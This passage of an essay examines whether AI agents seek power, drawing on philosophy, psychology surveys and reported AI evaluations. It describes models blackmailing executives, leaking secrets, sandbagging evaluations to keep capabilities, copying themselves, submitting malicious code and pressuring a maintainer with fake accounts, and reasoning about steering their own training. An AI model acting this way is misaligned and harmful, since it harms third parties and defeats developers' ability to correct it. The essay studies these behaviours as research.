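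LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether developers can be relied on to get such things right. LeCun compared a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He also said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this supported his own point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people and had to change it later. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

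### How the agent decides

Turner and colleagues' original theorems describe agents that always make the best possible choice for their goals, which neither people nor trained AI systems do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxed this assumption. They found that agents tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which means roughly that changing their goals can redirect them towards different outcomes. If most of those outcomes require power, most goals will lead the agent to seek it. The thesis can therefore apply to agents that make mistakes, as people do.

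However, this makes the conclusion depend on how an agent's goals affect its choices. Thorstad illustrates this problem with an example he calls Dreamland. In Turner and colleagues' model, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them in a single state forever. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of harmless ones, where an agent can count sheep in many ways but never leave. With enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering the network.

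If the theorem described real agents, developers could make a dangerous machine harmless by offering it Dreamland. An intelligent agent seems more likely to see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. If so, to predict what an agent will do, we need to know which differences between states matter to it as well as how many states it could reach.

Turner now argues that instrumental convergence can't follow from facts about the world alone. The world determines which plans would work and how much chance of success an agent would give up by avoiding the harmful ones. Whether the agent avoids them depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose a harmful plan has a 95% chance of success and a harmless one has a 90% chance. An agent that considers only success will choose the harmful plan, while an agent that rules out harmful plans will choose the harmless one, even if both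 agents have the same goal and the same information.

Belmi and Laurin studied who is willing to play politics to get ahead, and found that people differ in this way too. Our employee may badly want the manager's job, know that a few compliments to the director would get it for her, and still not offer them.

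## Would an agent that wants only freedom and its own goals stop at limited power?

Suppose our employee gets the specialist post. Nobody checks her work or sets her hours, and she can look after her father when he needs her. If she wanted only freedom, she should lose interest in the manager's job, and her colleagues would have no reason to fear her ambition. If AI systems and other agents also wanted power only for freedom and their own goals, they might stop seeking more once they had enough.

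But even the employee might not stop there. The next director could abolish her post, or her father could need care that costs more than a specialist earns. Either would give her a reason to seek more power, even if she likes power no more than she did before.

### A desire that can be satisfied

The hopeful argument is that an agent that wants autonomy might need fairly little power, and could leave other people's freedom alone. Lammers and colleagues found in 2016 that gaining autonomy satisfied people's desire for power. Freedom from others also seems to have an upper limit, which someone reaches when nobody can interfere with them, whereas influence can grow until they control everyone.

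People who feel in control of their own lives may also treat others better. In 2018, Aleksandra Cislak and three colleagues used three surveys to ask people how much power they had over others and how much control they had over their own lives. Participants also answered questions about verbal aggression, such as whether they can't help getting into arguments, or about exploitativeness, such as whether they would happily profit at others' expense. The table shows how many points aggression or exploitativeness differed for each extra point of power among people with equal control, and for each extra point of control among people with equal power.

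| Participants | Tendency | Power over others | Control over own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 793 Polish adults | Verbal aggression | +0.21 | −0.17 |
| 445 American employees | Exploitativeness | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| 557 Polish employees | Both combined | +0.16 | −0.31 |

The −0.12 for the Americans narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other estimates are reliable. People with more power over others also tended to feel more in control of their own lives (a correlation of 0.44 in the first survey). Because of this overlap, the negative link between control over one's life and aggression appeared only when Cislak and colleagues compared people with similar power over others. Without that comparison, the correlation in the first survey was almost zero (0.01).

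The third survey covered ordinary staff, middle managers and top managers. On six-point scales, top managers reported much more power over others than ordinary staff did (5.3 against 2.7) and somewhat more control over their own lives (5.0 against 4.1). The researchers estimated that the extra power went with 0.42 points more aggression and exploitativeness, and the extra control with 0.27 points less. Overall, top managers scored 0.24 points higher than ordinary staff on aggression and exploitativeness, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

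These results fit the hopeful reading, but they come from surveys taken at a single point in time. Cislak and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive people may feel more powerful and less in control of their lives, which would produce the same pattern. They also measured how much power people had, not how much they wanted or when they would stop seeking it. Someone who isn't aggressive may still want to run the company. And if our employee had sought freedom by becoming the manager, she would also have gained influence, along with any effects it has on people.

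### Power as protection

Thomas Hobbes thought that even people with modest wants would keep seeking power. In the chapter "Of the Difference of Manners" in *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that people in general have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. Some people could be content with moderate power, he argued, but they can't be sure of keeping what they need to live well unless they acquire more. The employee is in this position if a new director could abolish her post. To be safe, she would need to have influence over the director or become the director herself.

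Hobbes's example was kings, who have the most power and still work to secure it, at home through laws and abroad through wars. Once their power is secure, they want something new, such as fame, pleasure or flattery. Hobbes thought that happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next, so people want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones. Someone who doesn't know what she will want in ten years has a reason to gather the kind of power that would help with almost anything. Turner and colleagues expressed a similar idea mathematically by averaging an agent's prospects over many possible goals.

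In a later chapter, Hobbes added that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others who would gladly live "within modest bounds" then have to expand too, because they could not hold out for long by defence alone. If he was right, people who enjoy control over others, like those who paid to control strangers' earnings in the economic experiments, may force everyone else to compete for power to protect themselves, even if they make up only a quarter of the population.

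Hobbes's anxious person masters everyone she can until she sees no other power great enough to endanger her, so only dominance can satisfy her desire for power. We can't learn from the satiation experiments how common such people are, because participants who recalled a time when they were free did not have to defend that freedom against anybody. We don't know whether they would have wanted more power if they had expected to lose their freedom.

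However, Hobbes thought some people could find security without fighting for it. He wrote that people who fear oppression either strike first or seek help from society, and that people who love comfort or learning tend to obey a common power that protects them. If a court will enforce the employee's contract, she doesn't need to become director to keep her post. Hobbes's argument is strongest when nobody can provide such protection, or when an agent has no reason to trust it.

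### Goals that are never finished

An agent may also keep seeking power because its goal always leaves more to do. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument against the hope that an AI system would eventually have enough. People want only so much oxygen, but someone who wants to improve the world could go on for a very long time if she kept finding easy ways to do it. An AI system with many complex preferences would need only one open-ended preference to keep wanting more, even if it could satisfy all the others.

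The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an agent can always want to achieve more without always wanting more power. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible could do more with a hospital of her own, but she may stay in her small practice because running a hospital would take her away from her patients for years. How much power an agent seeks depends on how much it gains from each increase and what it gives up.

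Whether the agent would stop at limited power also depends on how much time it has. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the system might not have time to hack into other machines and use them. He doesn't think we can rely on short deadlines, since people will also want AI systems to help a company grow over five years or manage their retirement savings.

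Conversely, an agent with a modest goal may still seek a great deal of power, because more power can make it more certain of achieving that goal. Suppose an agent only has to deliver one parcel and would gain nothing from delivering a second. If it could easily take over the city's traffic lights, it would still have a reason to do so, because the parcel would be a little more likely to arrive.

### Freedom from human correction

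When the employee escapes her supervisor, she is still subject to the law, her bank and the firm's director. Developers control an AI system largely through their ability to stop it, retrain it or change its instructions. A system that wanted to be free of others' control would want to escape this, even if it had no wish to give anyone orders. But people would need that control to correct the system if its goals were wrong. So although a desire for freedom looks milder in a person than a desire for power over others, it may be more worrying in an AI system.

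An agent whose goals conflict with other people's can't gain autonomy without taking some power from them, as in Tarsney's example of the pizza order. If developers can no longer switch off an AI system, they have lost some of their power over it, whether or not the system cares about them.

Even if people lost control of one AI system, they would still be far from losing control of the world. Thorstad distinguishes seeking power from seeking it to a catastrophic degree, and argues that an agent could resist shutdown without trying to disempower humanity. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. An AI system that wanted to be left alone might copy itself to a computer in the desert and seek no further power.

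However, the system's developers would presumably try to get it back, and it would then have Hobbes's problem. Tarsney lists, as one reason to think a superhuman agent's pursuit of power would be dangerous, that it might wipe people out or enslave them so that they could not threaten its power later. The agent would have reason to do this even if it did not enjoy ruling people, as long as it expected them to interfere otherwise and had no easier way to stop them.

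One response is to satisfy some of an AI system's preferences so that it has less reason for conflict with its developers. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers a system that largely wants to help and can't yet plausibly disempower its developers, but wants high scores so much that it does sloppy safety work. If developers satisfied that desire, the system might concentrate on the work itself. Refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The proposal applies only if, among other conditions, the developers haven't caught the system behaving dangerously and satisfying it doesn't make it much more ambitious. It also treats avoiding unintended motives as the first line of defence.

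This resembles the firm's solution of offering our employee the specialist post, but it would be harder to apply to a desire for autonomy. Developers can give a system a high score without giving up any control over it, but they would have to give up control to make it autonomous. They could grant it some independence, such as a free choice of methods, and keep the ability to switch it off. Whether that would satisfy the system depends on how much the remaining risk of interference matters to its goals.

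### Choosing between independence and control

A simple calculation shows when such an agent would stop at independence. Suppose it has a goal worth 1 to it, and there is a 20% chance that other people will block the goal. It has three options:

- It can do nothing, which costs nothing and leaves the risk at 20%.
- It can make itself independent, which costs 0.05 and cuts the risk to 5%.
- It can take control of the others, which costs 0.20 and removes the risk.

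The agent neither likes nor dislikes power. For each option, it multiplies the value of the goal by the chance of achieving it and subtracts what it would lose by taking that option. It then chooses the option with the highest result. Doing nothing gives it 0.80, independence gives it 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and control gives it 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. It therefore chooses independence, as the hopeful reading predicts. The next table shows what happens if we change the numbers.

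| Situation | Do nothing | Independence | Control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Independence |
| Control costs only 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Control |
| Goal worth 10, original costs | 8.00 | 9.45 | 9.80 | Control |
| Control costs 0.02, and the agent values others' freedom at 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Independence |

In the second row, the agent takes control because it now has to give up little to get it. In the third, it has to give up as much as in the first, but the goal is worth ten times more, so the remaining 5% risk is an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 0.05. The agent doesn't want power for its own sake any more in these cases than in the first.

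We can work out the turning point. Let V be the value of the goal, c the cost of control and f the value the agent places on others' freedom. Independence gives it 0.95V − 0.05, and control gives it V − c − f. Control is the better choice when:

0.05V > c + f − 0.05

With the original costs and no concern for others' freedom, the agent takes control once its goal is worth more than 3. Valuing others' freedom at 0.10 raises this threshold to 5, so an agent whose goal was worth 10 would still take control. It would refrain only if it valued others' freedom at more than 0.35. A fixed amount of concern for others may therefore restrain an agent in everyday matters but fail when the stakes are high.

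Making independence safer also makes control less attractive. If independence cut the risk of interference to 1% instead of 5%, an agent with no concern for others would prefer control at the original cost only if its goal were worth more than 15. The court makes independence safer for our employee when it protects her contract. But a stronger guarantee against interference would also make an AI system harder to correct.

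The example leaves out the chance that an attempt to take control will fail. If the goal is worth 10 and the agent loses it completely when the attempt fails, a failure rate above 3.5% makes independence the better choice again. Failure could also bring punishment, which would make the agent even more cautious.

Carlsmith's framework covers all of these considerations. He compares an AI system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, and asks how satisfied it would be with the alternative, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power, and how much it fears failure. He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking into her firm's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under another name. She might decide against it because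 she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or fears prison.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion without choosing particular numbers. He had shown that whether an agent prefers one kind of power or another, such as a veto over one outcome or a boost to the chance of another, can depend on its unknown goals. But absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, includes every veto and every boost, so no other position can be better for an agent that maximises the expected value of its goals, whatever they are. He adds that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, since a small loss of certainty only slightly reduces what the agent expects to achieve.

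We can therefore predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents that can gain only a little. Tarsney allows exceptions for agents that already expect to do very well without such power and for agents that would lose a lot by seeking it. Both exceptions apply in the first row of the table, where independence already gives the agent 0.90 and it would lose a lot by seeking control. In the second row, the agent would lose so little by seeking control that a small gain in certainty makes it worthwhile.

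Tarsney thinks that if AI systems instead live in a world like ours, with many other powerful agents, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for absolute power. Trying to get more power is risky, and it rules out things they may want, such as a quiet private life.

Carlsmith argues that if a superintelligent system could take over the world easily and in many different ways, even a slight preference for having taken over would be enough to make it try. It would face little risk of failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided anything it was unwilling to do. He finds such a system worryingly plausible, but he thinks we should try to avoid creating that situation and may well succeed.

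How well an agent's scruples would restrain it depends on what they are about. A system that objects only to lying can look for an honest way to take control, but one that objects to other people losing their freedom, as in the last row of the table, would object to any way of controlling them. Even then, its concern for their freedom would have to outweigh what it could gain.

### Do people hold back by choice?

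At the table's original costs, where control costs 0.20, an agent that values others' freedom at 0.10 and an agent that doesn't care about it at all both choose independence. They choose differently only when the cost of control is low. So the fact that most people never try to rule over others doesn't show that wanting freedom and one's own goals naturally leads to limited power. If we observe people only when the cost of power is high, we can't tell which kind of agent they resemble.

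Thorstad argues that very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity, partly because they would fail, but also because most find world domination rather unappealing. Most people would probably say they find it unappealing, but hardly anyone has had the opportunity to take such control, so we have little evidence about what they would do.

In the economic experiments, many participants declined cheap control over strangers, which suggests that they don't want influence as an end. But the strangers could not interfere with the participants' goals, so the participants had no instrumental reason to control them. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would decline power when they have such a reason, which is what matters here.

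Rulers have had far better opportunities, and Hobbes was right that many kings used their power to secure more. But people who reach a throne and keep it are not a random sample, because those who wanted a quiet life had more reason to abdicate and the less ruthless were easier to overthrow. The history of kings is evidence that great power doesn't always satisfy people, but we can't infer from it what our employee would do with that much power.

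Carlsmith argues that people hold back both because of what they want and because of limits on what they can do. Societies prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he doubts that any of us could be trusted with unlimited options. If he is right, we can't infer from people's behaviour that an agent with the same motives but much greater abilities would stop where they do, because those abilities would remove some of the limits that hold people back.

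An AI system could also have motives that make it less likely than a person to seek power. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power even when it would serve their goals. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than a liking for power, so agents might still choose power more often than not. But developers can try to train this aversion into their systems, and Tarsney accepts that future systems may have values that predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

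## Do AI models seek power when it serves the goal they are given?

If researchers gave our employee a new goal and asked her to choose between the two jobs again, she would remember her first answer. But they can put an AI model in the same situation hundreds of times with no memory of earlier runs, change one sentence in its instructions, and count how often it seeks power. This lets them vary the goal and the usefulness of power separately, which nobody has done with people.

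A model that seeks power in such a test may be pursuing the goal in its instructions, in which case it should stop when power no longer helps. But it may also tend to seek power whatever its goal. Or it may be imitating people. Models learn from human writing, including novels about ambitious courtiers and stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so a model might seek power because the characters in such stories usually do.

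### Changing the goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment of this kind, gave sixteen models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to the email of a simulated company. In some versions, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. In others, the company planned to replace the model. Testing these conditions separately showed that either one could be enough, without the other, to make a model act against the company. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets to a competitor when they had no other way to achieve their goal or avoid replacement.

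Instrumental convergence predicts that a model will misbehave over a goal conflict even when it isn't being replaced. It doesn't as easily explain why a model would misbehave over replacement when there is no goal conflict. A model whose only goal is the one it was given has no reason to object to a successor that would pursue that goal just as well.

Imitation of fiction could explain both results. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns from company email that an executive is having an affair, shortly before he is due to shut the model down. In a thriller, blackmail would be the predictable next step. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping the plot but giving the model a goal that blackmail would undermine, such as protecting the executive's reputation. A model that was imitating the story would still blackmail him.

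*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares models trained in different ways. It describes cases in which a model that was told to make money tried to copy itself. The model may have done this because copies might help it make money, or because it was imitating science fiction, in which machines often copy themselves. To tell which, we would need to see what the same model does when given other goals.

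*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI systems. GPT-5 deceived people less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the goals that testers put in its standing instructions significantly affected how often it did so. Deception is not the same as seeking power, but GPT-5 sometimes did badly in evaluations on purpose so that nobody would remove capabilities useful for a long-term goal. On Tarsney's broad definition, keeping those capabilities counts as keeping power.

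Some of the instructions were strongly worded, like "Your only goal is X". This gives the model a goal, but it also suggests that nothing else matters, including honesty. If a model behaves differently after reading it, we can't tell whether the goal gave it a reason to deceive or the wording led it to disregard honesty. A better comparison would use equally strong wording for two goals, with deception helping to achieve only one of them.

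### A model that put pressure on a stranger

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a standard computer security exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

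In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). Nobody had asked the model to influence the maintainer. It appears to have tried because it treated the maintainer's software as a way to reach the data, which would make this a case of seeking influence as a means.

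The model had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They restarted the run just before the model submitted the code, gave it a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not affect anyone.

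With only about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond the exercise. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. This gap between what models acknowledged and what they did depends partly on the question, since it was clear in only three models when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on what a model says it would do, as Thorstad had to when he asked GPT-4o about curing cancer.

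Adding a section that told the model not to attack made much more difference, though Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays, which is alarming. Its behavior seems to have depended more on what the task allowed than on who would get hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model whether the maintainer was real, and it often gave bad reasons for thinking not. For example, it argued that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people. Our employee would be doing the same thing if she persuaded herself that the director really was a brilliant man on the day she needed his support.

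They think the model probably reasoned this way to complete its assigned task, though they say it is difficult to be sure. The replays can't confirm this, because they changed what the model knew about its target but not what it was trying to do, and getting into the maintainer's project looked useful in every replay. We would learn more about the motive if the protected data lay somewhere the maintainer's software could never reach, or if the model's task was to write a report on the network. If the model still put pressure on the maintainer in those replays, the task could not be the reason.

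### How common is this?

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises where earlier attempts to solve the problem had failed. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason they gave in their reasoning when they didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
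|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
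| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score but probably different motives. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it couldn't, so GPT-5.5 might attack if it had an easier opportunity. It was similarly hard to infer motives from the behavior of people who have never had the chance to take power. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

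These models all had similar tasks, so the differences between them must come from what each model can do and what it is willing to do for a goal, not from the goals themselves. Turner suggested this when he argued that the facts of a situation don't determine whether an agent will choose a harmful plan.

Some of the low scores may also come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, did so far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. The opposite may be true of GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might behave better, or at least differently, when it believes that real people are involved.

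Researchers can make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from records of real use. The scenarios varied whether the model faced replacement and how much autonomy it had. Varying the model's goal in the same setting would make the experiment close to the clean test described earlier for people.

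### Money for a phone number

Anthropic also investigated four incidents from its own security exercises in which models broke into real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious program in a public software library. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency and payment credentials to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service.

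This long chain of means resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will acquire resources whatever their final goal. It also resembles what the specialist post was supposed to show about our employee. Mythos 5 looked for money while it needed it for the next step, and went on without any once it had a free substitute. An agent that wanted money for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking. The evidence isn't very strong, though, because the search had already failed and the model may have given up.

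Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. In some cases, the models tried to abandon the exercise. One internal research model broke into other people's systems and stopped as soon as it identified them as real, but it carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

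When Anthropic recreated the software library incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models scored much lower in AISI's exercises, at 1% and 0.3%. The main difference may be that a model could succeed in Anthropic's simulation only by breaking the permitted limits. If so, these models are more likely to seek access they shouldn't have when they can't complete the task without it, as you would expect if their motive were instrumental. But the two tests differed in many other ways and counted different actions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

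We can't tell from the incidents whether the models would have done any of this without a task, since every model had one. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including ones from training, and found no other case as serious as these four. This makes it unlikely that its models often break into systems for no reason. However, the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that tried to gain control of something inside a closed environment.

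Imitation surely plays some part in how models carry out such attacks, because people have written a great deal about breaking into computers. But a model can learn a method by imitation and still have its own reasons for using it. Imitation matters more when we try to infer a model's motives from its written reasoning. In one of AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 found two routes blocked and wrote "Deep breath" before considering what to do next. A model doesn't breathe, so it must have picked up the phrase from people. When a model writes that it wants something, it may have picked that up in the same way, so changes in its behaviour are better evidence of its motives than its own account.

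### Protecting goals from training

Besides power, Bostrom's list of things that should be useful for many goals includes keeping one's goals unchanged, because an agent that wants something today can expect to get less of it if somebody gives it different goals tomorrow. Developers change a model's goals through training, so a model that wanted to protect its goals would have to think about how training works.

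Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons that its answers might become training material, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. They noticed this while reading records of ordinary behavioural tests at Apollo Research. They had not tried to provoke it, and the tests did not mention training or future models. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only until its training was over.

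In the examples in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, a LessWrong post by N8 Programs (2026), GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The post quotes the model calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". The model was trying to preserve its goals, as Bostrom predicted, but these included a willingness to let people shut it down, and Bostrom also predicted that agents will try to stay in existence. One convergent means, preserving goals, can therefore conflict with another, self-preservation, depending on what the agent's goals are.

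No tester gave GLM-5.3 the goal of protecting its values, so its behaviour did not follow from an assigned goal, whereas Mythos 5's seems to have. It could come from goals the model acquired in training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A model that learns to predict what will earn a reward may also start to predict how the reward will change it. OpenAI saw something related in one of its models. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about what its testers wanted that the researchers could not easily tell whether it thought it was in training.

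Imitation is also a serious possibility. According to N8 Programs, GLM-5.3 justified its view of shutdown with what it called "P(Doom) reasoning". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe among people who worry about AI, and the model must have learned the term from their writing. It may have learned from the same writing how training shapes a model and what a well-behaved model should think about it. If so, it could have learned the opposite attitude from different texts. A developer could check by training two copies of a model, one of them on data with no discussion of AI risk, and comparing how often they reason this way.

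### Could training turn power into an end?

In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that power is useful to optimal agents with many different goals. Alexander Turner has since argued that trained systems may also come to want power for itself. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or other people's cooperation. Each time a system gains power and completes the task, training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that this includes a tendency to gain power for the system's own sake and not only for the user's.

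This directly challenges Zador and LeCun, who trace the urge to dominate to natural selection. Training, like natural selection, favours behaviour that works, so it might also give a machine an urge for power.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that he could not see what this adds to the usual worry about instrumental convergence. Turner had predicted that capable systems would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern would expect both from any flexible agent that handles many kinds of tasks. He argued that to do its job well, such an agent must sometimes keep some savings or buy a little extra computing capacity without knowing what it will need them for, just as people buy insurance.

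He also doubted that means and ends can be clearly separated inside an agent. At some point an agent has to act without asking for a further reason. One could say that a muscle contracts for the sake of contracting when a nerve signals it, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. Similarly, if part of a trained system always seeks power without a further reason, the system as a whole may still be using power as a means.

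Gwern is right that the two motives would look the same in most tasks, because power usually helps. They would lead to different behavior when power doesn't help. A system with a habit of gaining power might keep doing so when a simpler plan would work better, or after it had more than enough. In the previous section's calculation, independence was better than control by only 0.10 at the original costs. If training had also given the agent a liking for control worth more than 0.10, it would have taken control instead, even with the same goal, costs and risks. A developer could have reassured the original agent by making its independence more secure, but that would not satisfy an agent that liked control enough.

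The incidents don't show that training has produced a liking for power itself. Mythos 5 seems to have sought access for use in its exercise, and Gwern expects a model to seek power only for such a purpose. But nobody offered it power that was useless for the exercise, so it could have had such a liking without showing it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the reasoning used to excuse these attacks came from training that favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic found examples of such biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made them rarer. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement steadily makes the habit worse, at least in those training runs.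 Nobody has yet reported the same measurement for power-seeking. That would require offering the model, at several points in training, power that could not help with its task, and checking whether it became more willing to give something up to get it.
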